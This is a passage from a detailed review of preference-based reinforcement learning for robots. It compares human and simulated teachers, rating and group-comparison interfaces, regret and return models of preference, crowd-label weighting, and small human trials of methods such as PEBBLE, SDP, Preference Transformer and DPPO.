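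If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. R4 uses a smooth version of the ranks, so that small changes in the reward model change the loss. Only the order of the classes matters, not whether a person thinks "good" is slightly or vastly better than "neutral".

With simulated teachers, R4 achieved higher final returns than PEBBLE, SURF, QPA and an earlier rating method on four of six locomotion tasks. Kharyal and colleagues counted one rating as one comparison, so the comparison methods used twice as many clips for the same number of answers. This count doesn't exaggerate how much viewing time R4 saves. A rating can also carry more information than a comparison, up to two bits on a four-point scale.

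The researchers then recruited eight people, who rated 159 clips of an arm reaching for a target, 115 clips of a hopping robot, or both. The whole session took about an hour. People chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes, and some classes contained only a single clip. They trained each reward model on 100 randomly chosen ratings. With the hopping robot, R4 earned an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for the earlier rating method. The researchers didn't ask the same people for comparisons, so the results don't show that ratings are a better use of human time than comparisons.

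The workload result has the same gap. Kharyal and colleagues present an average NASA-TLX score of 2.05 out of 7 as evidence that rating is easy. But the three methods that Tung and colleagues tested with comparisons had median scores from 1.83 to 2.67, so 2.05 isn't unusually low. Even this is weak evidence, because the two studies had different participants and tasks. Kharyal and colleagues also cite better evidence for ratings, an earlier study by White and colleagues in which people found ratings less demanding than comparisons.

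It isn't clear how many people the 2.05 is based on. The first three participants didn't fill in the questionnaire, which leaves five, but the published averages for the separate questions fit seven completed forms. Perhaps some people filled in one for each task. Even with seven independent forms, the 95% confidence interval for mental demand would run from about 1 to 3.6. That is enough to suggest that an hour of rating isn't exhausting, but not to detect a half-point difference between two ways of answering.

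### Judging whole groups

Kompatscher and colleagues compared two forms of answer, allowing the same amount of time for each. Their interface arranges up to about 200 clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. The user selects two groups and says which is better. The program pairs clips across the groups, making as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, and labels every pair with that answer. If each group has eight clips, one judgement produces eight labelled pairs.

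The researchers taught a simulated robot a double backflip with 1,032 such pairs in 34 minutes, or about two seconds per pair. For a fairer test, they recruited ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning. Each spent 21 minutes using the group interface and 21 minutes comparing single pairs.

| Measure | Single pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | baseline | 86.7% more |
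| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The extra preferences are less useful than the same number of separate answers, because eight labels from one judgement are right or wrong for similar reasons. In simulation, Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number of preferences. Group comparisons chosen by the program did significantly worse than single pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user, who could see the true returns when choosing, did slightly better than single pairs, but the difference was not significant.

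The evidence that people give more preferences with the group interface is much stronger than the evidence that they train better robots with it. Nine of the ten participants gave more preferences with it. If the interface made no difference, nine or more would do so only about 1% of the time, so the increase is probably real. Seven of the ten trained a better robot with it, but seven or more would do so by chance about 17% of the time. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the higher return is statistically significant. When each person trains only one robot per interface, a few lucky training runs can easily produce a large average difference.

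Although the experts spent equal time answering with each interface, they rated the group interface as harder to use, as well as more efficient and more useful. One expert who praised its efficiency also found it more mentally demanding. They had 30 minutes of training with the two interfaces beforehand, longer than they spent answering with either one. Someone who wants to teach a robot a single task could spend more time learning the faster interface than it saves.

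## Do people answer as simulated teachers do?

A simulated teacher picks the clip with the higher total reward. People watching the same two clips often choose differently. Some of these differences are mistakes, which more answers can correct. Others arise because people judge the clips by something other than total reward, and more answers only make those differences clearer.

### The same clips, two teachers

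In *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), people and a program judged the same pairs of three-second clips. The clips came from offline datasets and showed a four-legged "ant" navigating a maze (AntMaze), a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, and a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. Each dataset had 100 to 1,000 pairs. The paper reports the agreement rates only in a graph and describes disagreement as "quite high across all tasks".

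In one AntMaze pair, the person chose based on which way the ant was heading, but the program's reward did not depend on direction. In another, the program selected the ant that was closer to the goal, although that ant had flipped over. The program also did not account for a fall by the walker.

The people in this comparison were the researchers themselves, who expected crowd workers to give noisier answers. Their instructions also sometimes conflicted with the reward. For example, they had to mark down an ant heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to it than the other ant was, and a walker about to fall, even if it had travelled further. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the instructions. This shows that the rewards don't fully describe what these researchers wanted, but it doesn't show how often other people would disagree with the program.

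On the arm tasks, where the reward is sparse, the program also couldn't rank two clips if neither reached success. People had instructions to favour the clip in which the gripper had caught the object.

### Newer measurements on robot arms

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated recordings of trained robots by how well the robots completed the task. The table shows how closely their ratings matched the benchmarks' scores. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and guessing would give 50% in that column.

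| Suite | Correlation with the benchmark | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, ten tasks | 0.78 | about 79% |
| MuJoCo locomotion | 0.57 | about 70% |
| Assistax, care tasks | 0.36 | about 62% |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | about 59% |

Across the suites, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 with each other, which by the same conversion means they agreed on about 82% of pairs. On Meta-World, the benchmark therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging because most robot-arm studies rely on Meta-World, but the result comes from only two raters, who scored whole attempts instead of comparing short clips. The lower figures partly reflect things that are difficult to judge on video, such as how hard a care robot presses on a person's arm.

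*R2S-Eval* (2026) used a task closer to a normal query. Three annotators each chose the better of two videos of a robot performing the same task. They were unanimous on 78.5% of 200 video pairs from LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, and on 80.0% of 200 pairs from a simulator calibrated to real robots. When the annotators split, two of the three still agreed, so two annotators agreed on about 86% of video pairs on average. The best a program could do is always give the majority's answer, which would match an individual annotator about 93% of the time.

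People agree more when asked only whether the robot succeeded. In *PROVE* (2026), which covers robots that move around and handle objects, two annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 1,000 recordings. Annotators also reviewed 8,677 recordings on which the simulator's own success test disagreed with PROVE, a separate automatic judge. They saw neither verdict and sided with PROVE 95% of the time. The simulator's test must be wrong less often overall, since these were only the disputed recordings, but people evidently found its mistakes easy to see.

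### Moments that count for more

The standard model adds up the rewards of all steps in a clip with equal weight. Kim and colleagues doubt that people do this. They cite an eye-tracking study in which video-game players reacted more slowly and moved their eyes more at moments that could bring a large reward or penalty. A moment's value can also depend on what came before it. In a double backflip, an observer can't tell from the robot's position alone whether it is on its first or second rotation.

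Their model, also called Preference Transformer, allows for both:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t\, \hat r^2_t}$$

A transformer, the type of network used in language models, summarises the clip up to each step $t$ and turns that summary into the reward $\hat r_t$. An attention layer then scores how relevant each step is to every other step. The weight $w_t$ is the average of these scores for step $t$, so it depends on the whole clip. The weights in a clip add up to 1.

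Suppose one walker moves steadily, while another moves faster and then falls.

| Clip | Rewards | Weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walk | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 1.0 |
| Fast walk and fall, equal weights | 3, 3, 1, −1 | 0.25 each | 1.5 |
| Fast walk and fall, more weight on the fall | 3, 3, 1, −1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.0 |

With equal weights, the model gives the steady walk a 38% chance of winning. With more weight on the fall, the chance is 73%.

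In two AntMaze recordings that Kim and colleagues examined, the learned weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over. This is weak evidence that people focus on such moments. On AntMaze, robots trained with the new model outscored those trained with the standard model by 29 points when people gave the answers and by 24 points when the program did. The program weights every step equally, so much of the advantage probably has another cause, such as the model's use of earlier steps.

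### Good choices and good outcomes

People may also judge whether the robot is doing the right thing, regardless of how much reward it has collected so far. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, formalise this as *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

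$V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the robot can earn from state $s$. Suppose a gripper starts five moves from a handle and loses one point per move until it gets there.

| Clip | Best possible from the start | Earned in the clip | Best possible from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the handle | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two moves away from it | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Both clips have a return of −2, so a teacher that compares returns can't separate them. The regret model puts the difference in regret into the Bradley-Terry formula and gives the move towards the handle a 98% chance of being preferred. The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't yet lost any points, and another that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. The car about to crash has the higher return, but the car that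 escapes has the lower regret.

This formula applies when actions have predictable results. When chance is involved, regret compares the expected results of the actions, so buying a lottery ticket can be a bad choice even if the ticket wins.

#### The human data

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online, using a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move usually cost one or two. Participants first learned these amounts and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes.

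After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. On answers not used to fit the models, the return model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of 54% (average loss 0.62), compared with 57% for the regret model (0.57) and 50% for guessing (0.69). The regret model was clearly the better predictor, but both models left most of the variation unexplained.

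When Knox and colleagues compared only pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed, which the return model can't explain. However, participants had learned the exact value of every outcome, which someone watching a robot arm would not know. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is harder when they don't know what the robot can do.

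Using regret doesn't correct a poor reward either. In the earlier drawer example, the closed drawer scored 140 points and the open one 138. Each clip ends in the same situation it began in, so the robot has used 25 steps that could have earned 10 points each, or 250 in total. The regret is therefore 110 for the closed drawer and 112 for the open one, and the regret model also slightly favors the closed drawer.

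#### If the learner assumes the wrong model

Most algorithms assume that people compare returns. If people compare regret instead, the reward model will learn how far each action falls short of the best action, not the action's reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. The correct learned value would be zero for the best action in any state and negative for every other action. If the model learned these values perfectly and all episodes had the same length, a robot that maximised them would still behave optimally.

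Answers based on regret can contain information that answers based on return lack. Suppose an episode ends when the gripper reaches the handle. A reward of −1 per move makes the robot hurry, while +1 per move makes it stay away from the handle forever. Yet for clips of equal length, a teacher that compares returns gives the same answers under both rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour, and that unlimited answers based on return sometimes don't. Fixed-length episodes avoid the problem with the handle.

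The return model remains popular because it is simpler to use, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). That paper takes the reverse approach and tries to get people to answer as the algorithm assumes. Contrastive preference learning, one of the offline methods tested on Meta-World, builds on the regret model and learns the policy directly, so it does not need to calculate the best possible return during training.

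### What the reward leaves out

Five volunteers answered queries in a test of *Residual Reward Models*. The screen showed each clip's true return to help with doubtful pairs. Even so, when the clip with the higher return looked clumsy or indirect, most volunteers chose the other one. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. Any rate of agreement with a simulated teacher measured in this test would probably be too high, because the volunteers could see the returns that such a teacher uses to choose.

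Humanoid robots provide more extreme examples. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents simple programs that earned a high reward on walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Nine of 67 trained policies also earned more than 75% of the reference reward on these tasks, and the raters found all nine unnatural. An oracle teacher would prefer any of them to a normal walk that earned less.

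People's sense of what looks natural is useful but less consistent than their judgement of task completion. Across the suites, the correlation between the two raters was 0.54 for naturalness and 0.83 for task completion. The raters were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World.

### Slips and lasting differences

Suppose the benchmark's reward ranks a fast, stumbling walk above a slow, steady one. Anna agrees with the reward but presses the wrong key 10% of the time. Ben prefers the steady walk and presses the wrong key just as often. The table shows how often each person's majority answer contradicts the reward when they answer the same query several times.

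| Person | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| Ben | 90% | 97.2% | 99.91% |

Repeating a question almost eliminates Anna's errors, but it makes Ben's disagreement with the reward nearly certain. Asking about new pairs has a similar effect on a reward model. Anna's errors largely cancel out because they don't consistently favour one kind of walk, while Ben's answers consistently train the model to favour a steady one. If the robot is for Ben, the model should learn this preference, even though that lowers the benchmark score.

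RIME's filter, designed for slips, reverses answers to which the reward model gives a very low probability. This corrects Anna's slips, but if the model has already learned from people like Anna, it could also reverse Ben's honest answers.

Asking people the same question twice helps separate slips from consistent differences in judgment. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the repeated pairs implied a slip rate of about 12% with the plain display. If those people had judged by the same criteria as a program, they would have agreed with it 88% of the time. Agreement of only 70% would mean that they also differed consistently from the program on about a quarter of the pairs. An overall agreement rate, such as the ones in *Preference Transformer*, isn't enough to separate slips from consistent differences.

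#### When people rarely err

People can answer accurately if the question is clear. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, found an average human error rate of 6.2% over 600 queries. Their method, ANOLE, trains a robot on many versions of a task, such as running in different directions, and then uses ten comparisons to work out which version a person wants.

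ANOLE treats preference queries as a game of twenty questions in which some answers may be wrong. Ten reliable answers could pick out one of 1,024 candidates, but ANOLE considers only 18 so that it can tolerate two wrong answers. In this case, the simulated teacher was much less reliable than the person. At the person's error rate of 6.2%, more than two of the ten answers would be wrong in about 2% of sessions, compared with 32% at the 20% error rate that Ren and colleagues used for their simulated teacher.

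Much of the accuracy comes from the display, which showed the robot's path as a line on a simple chart, along with the direction the robot was supposed to go. The person didn't have to work out the goal and couldn't see whether the robot stumbled, so personal taste could have little effect on the answer. The 6.2% figure is a good estimate of how often someone misreads a simple chart or answers by mistake, but not of how often people would disagree with a reward when watching a video of a robot arm.

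*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports a similar human error rate for video games, 5% to 10%. Simulated errors at that rate had little effect on most games.

### Answers from many people

When several people label the clips for one robot, their differences in judgment end up in the same dataset. Christiano and colleagues suggested that inconsistency between contractors was one reason human answers sometimes worked slightly worse than simulated ones in Atari. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) found that five people judging robot hands had mostly similar preferences but sometimes disagreed. The five saw different random samples of clips, which may explain some of the disagreement.

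One solution is to train and select the labellers. For *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning labelled clips from 30 tasks. The researchers gave the workers instructions and five worked examples for each task. The researchers also mixed in queries that experts had already answered, discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on those queries, and revised the instructions when they saw common problems.

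To test the procedure, Yuan and colleagues compared crowd labels with expert labels on only one simulated driving task, a left turn across traffic. Accuracy improved when workers saw the examples and again when the researchers added the filter, reaching 98% agreement with the experts. Agreement is high partly because the filter removes people who disagree with the experts. It removes careless workers, but it would also remove a careful worker who preferred a more cautious turn. The result therefore shows that a crowd can reproduce the experts' standard, which is useful if that standard is right.

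#### Weighting the votes

Another solution is to ask several people every question and combine their answers. A majority vote gives everyone the same influence, even though some people are much more reliable than others. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, instead estimate each person's reliability from how the answers agree:

1. Everyone answers the same set of queries, recorded as +1 for one clip and −1 for the other.
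2. The program calculates how strongly each person's answers vary together with everyone else's.
3. It derives a weight for each person from this table of covariances (its leading eigenvector).
4. It adds up the weighted votes, and the sign of the total decides the label.

This works if people's errors are independent. Two people's answers then match more often than chance only because both follow the correct answer, so someone who agrees with many others is probably reliable. Suppose three people have error rates of 10%, 30% and 40%. Their weights would be roughly 8:4:2, so the most reliable person outvotes the other two and the combined error rate is that person's 10%. A majority vote would be wrong 17% of the time.

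Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, mostly with error rates between 15% and 40%. They based this range on an earlier study that found human error rates of 12% to 37%. The weighted vote was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points.

The weights can also reveal a group like Ben's. In one test, 11 simulated users wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups gave similar answers and the separation disappeared. The program sorted 150 users into two groups well enough to recover each group's preferences with an error rate of about 1% or less.

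The tests used only simulated users and generously assumed that their errors were independent. If real users all overlook the same slight collision, they will look reliable because they agree. The method also requires every user to answer every query, so 1,000 labels from a crowd of 15 take 15,000 answers.

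## What happens when people train the robots?

A person can disagree with a benchmark's reward on many pairs of clips and still train a robot that does well on that benchmark. The disagreements may cancel out, or they may concern details that hardly affect what the robot does. To find out whether they matter, researchers have to have people answer the queries and then test the trained robot. Such experiments are much less common than those with simulated teachers, and they are usually small.

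### How often researchers ask people

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024. They found the papers by searching Google and going through papers that cite PEBBLE or Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. They included conference, journal and workshop papers but left out preprints, purely theoretical work and anything about language models.

At most half of the 44 papers tested their algorithm on anyone other than the authors. The list has 22 entries with outside participants and 23 without, but one paper by Metcalf and colleagues appears in both groups, so the true count is 21 or 22. Only nine of the 22 entries included non-experts, and none described its participants' gender, ethnicity and education in enough detail. Among the 18 entries that report the number of participants, the median is 19.

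Almost all of the best-known online methods (PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE, MRN, QPA and RIME) are in the group without participants. The largest study with participants is the delivery-van experiment by Knox and colleagues, which had 143 people and was mainly about how people choose between routes. Outsiders therefore trained a robot in fewer than 22 papers. The survey is incomplete, though, and leaves out *Uni-RLHF*, for which about 100 crowd workers labelled clips.

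### People in the training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran an early and unusually broad comparison of human and simulated answers. On their simulated robotics tasks, they trained some robots on 700 answers from contractors and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated answers. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful on most tasks, but they worked better for a four-legged robot called Ant. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which apparently helped it learn to walk.

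Later trials mostly compare a new method with PEBBLE, using far fewer answers.

| Method tested against PEBBLE | People | Simulated task | Queries per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot preference learning | 1 expert | close a window | 64 |
| Few-shot preference learning | 1 expert | close a door | 100 |
| Few-shot preference learning | 4 | reach a target with a simple arm | 48 |
| SDP | 7 | swing up a pendulum | 40 |
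| SDP | 12 | swing up a pole on a cart | 48 |
| Residual reward model | 5 | open a window | 400 |

#### Pre-training made the questions easier

Before testing their procedure with a person, Hejna and Sadigh added a skip button, chose half of the Meta-World queries at random instead of by ensemble disagreement, and let the robot practise for twice as long between sessions. For each task, an expert user who knew both preference learning and the benchmarks trained four robots side by side, two with few-shot preference learning and two with PEBBLE. On the door task, the user handled up to 400 queries in about an hour, or nine seconds per query including time spent waiting for the robots.

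PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window, while the pre-trained method did well with the same number of queries. The pre-trained method's advantage was less convincing on the door task, because PEBBLE also made some progress there.

On the two Meta-World tasks, the user also skipped fewer queries and agreed with the hidden reward more often when training the pre-trained robots. Towards the end of the window task, one query from the pre-trained method showed a closed window next to one that was still open. PEBBLE's query at the same stage showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. A robot that starts handling the object early gives people something they can judge, so they make fewer mistakes. Tests with an oracle teacher don't measure this benefit, because an oracle answers both kinds of query equally well.

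In the reaching task, four people each trained one robot with each method, and the pre-trained method did better for all four. It continued to perform well as long as the person's answers matched the true reward on at least 75% of queries. That threshold is only a rough guide because each person trained just one robot with the method.

These trials are too small to measure how much better one method is than another, because the expert trained only two robots per method on each task. The expert also answered far fewer queries than the simulated teacher, which answered 200 each for the window and door tasks, so a lower success rate with the expert wouldn't show that human answers are worse.

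#### Sixteen people and a swinging pole

Muslimani and Taylor recruited 16 people to test SDP, which pre-trains the reward model on random behaviour labelled as bad. There were two tasks, and three people did both. Each person trained one robot with SDP and one with PEBBLE, watching two-second clips one after the other and replaying them as often as they liked.

The people training the robots first watched examples of success and failure and read some advice. For instance, a pole that swings higher is better, and one that spins rapidly in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves. This advice makes their answers more consistent, but it also passes on part of the researchers' idea of progress. Someone teaching a robot a new task would have to work out such rules alone.

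On each task, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE, either at the end of training or on average throughout training. On the cart task, SDP also performed about as well with people as with a simulated teacher. This comparison with PEBBLE is the strongest of the three, because 12 people trained robots on the cart task. But the researchers picked both tasks because they need few answers, and neither involves handling an object.

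A session took 60 to 90 minutes. If each robot had its own budget, a person answered 80 or 96 queries per session, or one every 40 to 70 seconds or so. People probably spent most of that time on instructions and waiting, since the clips lasted only about four seconds per pair.

Muslimani and Taylor also report that the benefit of SDP didn't depend on people's background, but the groups are too small to support this. On the pendulum task, robots trained by people with a background in computer science had an average final return of 642, compared with 328 for the others. With seven participants, even this twofold difference isn't statistically significant. Of the 16 participants, 12 worked or studied in AI, so the study provides little evidence about other users.

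#### A trial that displayed the answer

In the trial in *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers answered 400 queries per robot, 20 at a time, during the first 200,000 training steps. The rough reward was the distance between the gripper and the window handle, and the volunteers' answers trained the correction to it. The robots learned faster and reached a higher success rate than with PEBBLE. If each of the five runs per method had its own 400 queries, the volunteers gave 4,000 answers across the two methods, or about 800 each.

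The volunteers had instructions to avoid ties, and the screen showed them each clip's true return. Most of them rejected high-scoring clips that looked clumsy, so they weren't simply copying the numbers. But they could use the numbers whenever they were unsure, which is when people make the most mistakes.

Suppose a person can't tell the clips apart in a fifth of the queries. Without the display, they would guess wrong in half of these cases, or 10% of all queries. With the display, those errors disappear. In the simulated tests described earlier, a 10% error rate was enough to make some methods perform much worse.

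The true return was displayed for both methods, so the display doesn't explain why the residual model did better. It may even have helped PEBBLE more, if PEBBLE's clips were harder to tell apart. The trial is reasonable evidence that the residual model can learn from answers that sometimes contradict the reward. It is much weaker evidence that 400 answers would be enough when the true return isn't available to display, which is when human answers are needed.

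In each of these trials, a new method's developers tested it against PEBBLE. The new methods mostly did better, as they had in simulation. But none of the trials compared two newer methods, so they can't show whether, for example, SURF or QPA would be the better choice for someone with an hour to give feedback.

### Do methods keep their order?

Offline learning makes it easier to compare several methods using human answers. Researchers collect one set of answers for a dataset and train every method on it. They can then have a program label the same pairs and see whether the ranking of the methods changes.

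#### Three reward models

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on human answers: the standard network, their own transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that also keeps information from earlier steps. The researchers gave the answers themselves. Each row of the table shows the average score over four datasets, with eight runs each. For the arm, the score is the success rate in per cent.

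| Tasks | Teacher | Standard | LSTM | Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Ant in a maze | people | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and walker | program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Hopper and walker | people | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm | people | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

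In the maze and on the arm, the models rank in the same order whether a program or people give the answers. On the locomotion tasks, the LSTM ranks first with simulated answers, but the transformer ranks first with human ones. The size of the gaps changes even more than the order. On locomotion, the transformer beats the standard model by half a point with simulated answers, which would hardly justify the extra complexity, and by 21 points with human answers.

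Nearly all of this difference comes from the one-legged hopper. On one hopper dataset, the standard model's score fell from 63 when the program answered the queries to 12 when people did. On another, the LSTM's score fell from 86 to 39, while the transformer's rose from 39 to 69. Scores on the walker barely depended on who had answered. Hopper scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 30 points or more for several of these averages, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

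Scores on individual mazes also changed with the teacher. The transformer averaged about 50 across the mazes with either the program or people, but on one large maze it scored 23 with the program and 42 with people, and on the other it scored 45 with the program and 20 with people.

Kim and colleagues also taught the hopper a double backflip, for which no benchmark reward exists. They gave 100 answers in each of three rounds as the robot practised. The transformer learned the trick from those 300 answers. The standard model failed, as expected, because it can't tell the first rotation from the second.

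#### From first place to fifth

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan and colleagues used crowd workers instead of researchers and varied both the offline algorithm and the reward model. The three algorithms they used are all designed to keep the policy close to the recorded data. IQL learns only from actions that occur in the data, CQL lowers its value estimates for other actions, and TD3BC penalizes departures from the recorded actions. The next table shows average scores on nine locomotion datasets, with three runs each and the rank in brackets.

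| Algorithm | Reward model | Program's answers | Crowd's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC | standard | 74.8 (1st) | 51.9 (5th) |
| IQL | standard | 73.7 (2nd) | 73.3 (1st) |
| IQL | transformer | 69.9 (3rd) | 69.1 (3rd) |
| TD3BC | transformer | 63.3 (4th) | 71.8 (2nd) |
| CQL | transformer | 52.1 (5th) | 55.7 (4th) |
| CQL | standard | 50.9 (6th) | 50.1 (6th) |

A researcher who tested only with the program would have picked TD3BC with the standard reward model, which is one of the worst combinations when people answer. On one walker dataset, it scored 86 with the program's labels and 26 with the crowd's. Poor labels can't fully explain the drop, because TD3BC scored 84 with the same crowd labels when it used the transformer instead. IQL's scores changed much less between the program and the crowd.

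Yuan and colleagues also tested the six combinations on mazes and on a robot hand. They had nine averages to compare, one for each of the three algorithms on each of the three groups of tasks. The transformer beat the standard model in four of them with simulated answers and in eight with the crowd's. These comparisons aren't independent, since the algorithms share labels, and some of the differences are less than a point. But the pattern matches the one in *Preference Transformer*, with different people and more algorithms. Tests with simulated teachers seem to understate the benefit of reward models that take a clip's history into account. That would make sense if people judge a clip by its key moments, whereas the program only adds up rewards.

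Human answers sometimes work better than simulated ones. On three simulated driving tasks, cars trained with IQL on crowdsourced answers succeeded in 71% of attempts on average, compared with 63% for cars trained on simulated answers and 70% for cars trained on a hand-written reward with eight components. The largest difference was on the left turn across traffic, where the success rate was 70% with crowdsourced answers and 52% with simulated ones. The cars trained on crowdsourced answers also drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely.

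#### Learning without a reward model

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, compared methods on 100 to 500 human answers per task. Their own method, DPPO, scores a policy by how closely its actions match those in the preferred clip and how far they are from those in the other one:

$$\text{score} = \log \frac{e^{-d^{+}}}{e^{-d^{+}} + e^{-\lambda d^{-}}}$$

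Here $d^{+}$ is the policy's average distance from the actions in the preferred clip, $d^{-}$ is its average distance from those in the rejected clip, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one policy has distances of 0.2 and 0.8, and another has distances of 1.2 and 1.8. If $\lambda$ were 1, both would score −0.44, because only the difference between the two distances would count. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, they score −0.60 and −0.85, so the policy that is farther from both clips scores lower.

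A few hundred answers cover only a small part of the data, so DPPO first trains a network to predict the person's choice and uses it to label other pairs of clips. The network could predict a strong preference between two clips that overlap almost completely, even though no person could tell them apart. An and colleagues therefore penalise it for predictions that differ from 50% on such pairs.

With human answers, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six locomotion datasets, while Preference Transformer averaged 67.8 with IQL and 62.2 with CQL. The ranking was the same when a program gave the answers. DPPO and the IQL version scored about the same as they had with people, but the CQL version did much worse.

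Repeating an experiment can affect the scores as much as changing the teacher. For the hopper and the walker, An and colleagues used the same human answers and method as Kim and colleagues, but got lower scores on all four datasets and much lower scores on two.

| Dataset | Preference Transformer, original | Preference Transformer, rerun | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 84.5 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
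| Walker, medium-replay | 71.3 | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 69.0 | 67.8 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 110.1 | 109.8 | 108.6 |
| Average | 83.7 | 70.2 | 85.0 |

DPPO leads by 15 points in the rerun and by about one in the original. The rerun had only five runs per dataset, and their results varied widely, so chance may account for much of the gap. An and colleagues also left out the ant mazes because they had found a serious bug in the simulator. Preference Transformer had its clearest advantage in those mazes.

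A similar check weakens DPPO's most striking result, in which training on a few hundred human answers appeared to work better than training on the true reward. With a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, DPPO averaged 75.7 over two datasets, while IQL trained on the true reward averaged 52.6. But Yuan and colleagues got an average of 81 from IQL and the true reward on datasets of the same name, so the IQL baseline in the DPPO comparison was probably weak.

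Muslimani and Taylor cite another direct test, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), in which Metcalf and colleagues worked with 50 people and also found that algorithms perform differently with simulated and human answers. Together, these comparisons suggest that a large lead in simulation often carries over to people, but a lead of a few points is weak evidence of which method will work better for them.

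### Physical robots

Two of the methods in the trials above also ran on a real Franka arm, but for those tests a program answered the queries instead of people. Hejna and Sadigh trained the policies in simulation, with 200 queries for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block, then copied the finished policies to the arm.

| Task and target | Few-shot preference learning | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first target | 6.1 cm from the target | 10.5 cm |
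| Reach, second target | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push a block, first target | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push a block, second target | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The pre-trained method got closer every time. But Hejna and Sadigh define success as ending within 2.5 cm of the target when reaching and within 5 cm when pushing, so its average attempt still missed on all four targets.

The arm in *Residual Reward Models* was more successful. Its policies were again trained in simulation, with a program answering the queries. After 600,000 training steps, it pushed a cube to its goal in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. It picked the cube up and carried it to the goal in 85% of attempts, compared with 0% for PEBBLE. After another 200,000 steps, the success rates for pushing were 95% and 90%.

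These results show that a policy trained in a simulator can work on a real arm, but not that a person could have taught it. The program answered 50 queries every 5,000 steps, or 6,000 over 600,000 steps if it continued throughout. A person taking five seconds per query would need more than eight hours to answer that many. Practising on the real arm at 20 steps per second would have taken another eight hours, not counting the time to put the cube back after each attempt.

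One way to reduce this effort is to have the robot learn less from people's answers. The 12 people who taught a real arm for Bıyık and colleagues answered only 15 questions per method, because the robot had only a few feature weights to learn. Torne and colleagues instead start from recordings of real arms, so the robot doesn't have to begin with random movement and people can spend their time comparing reasonable attempts.
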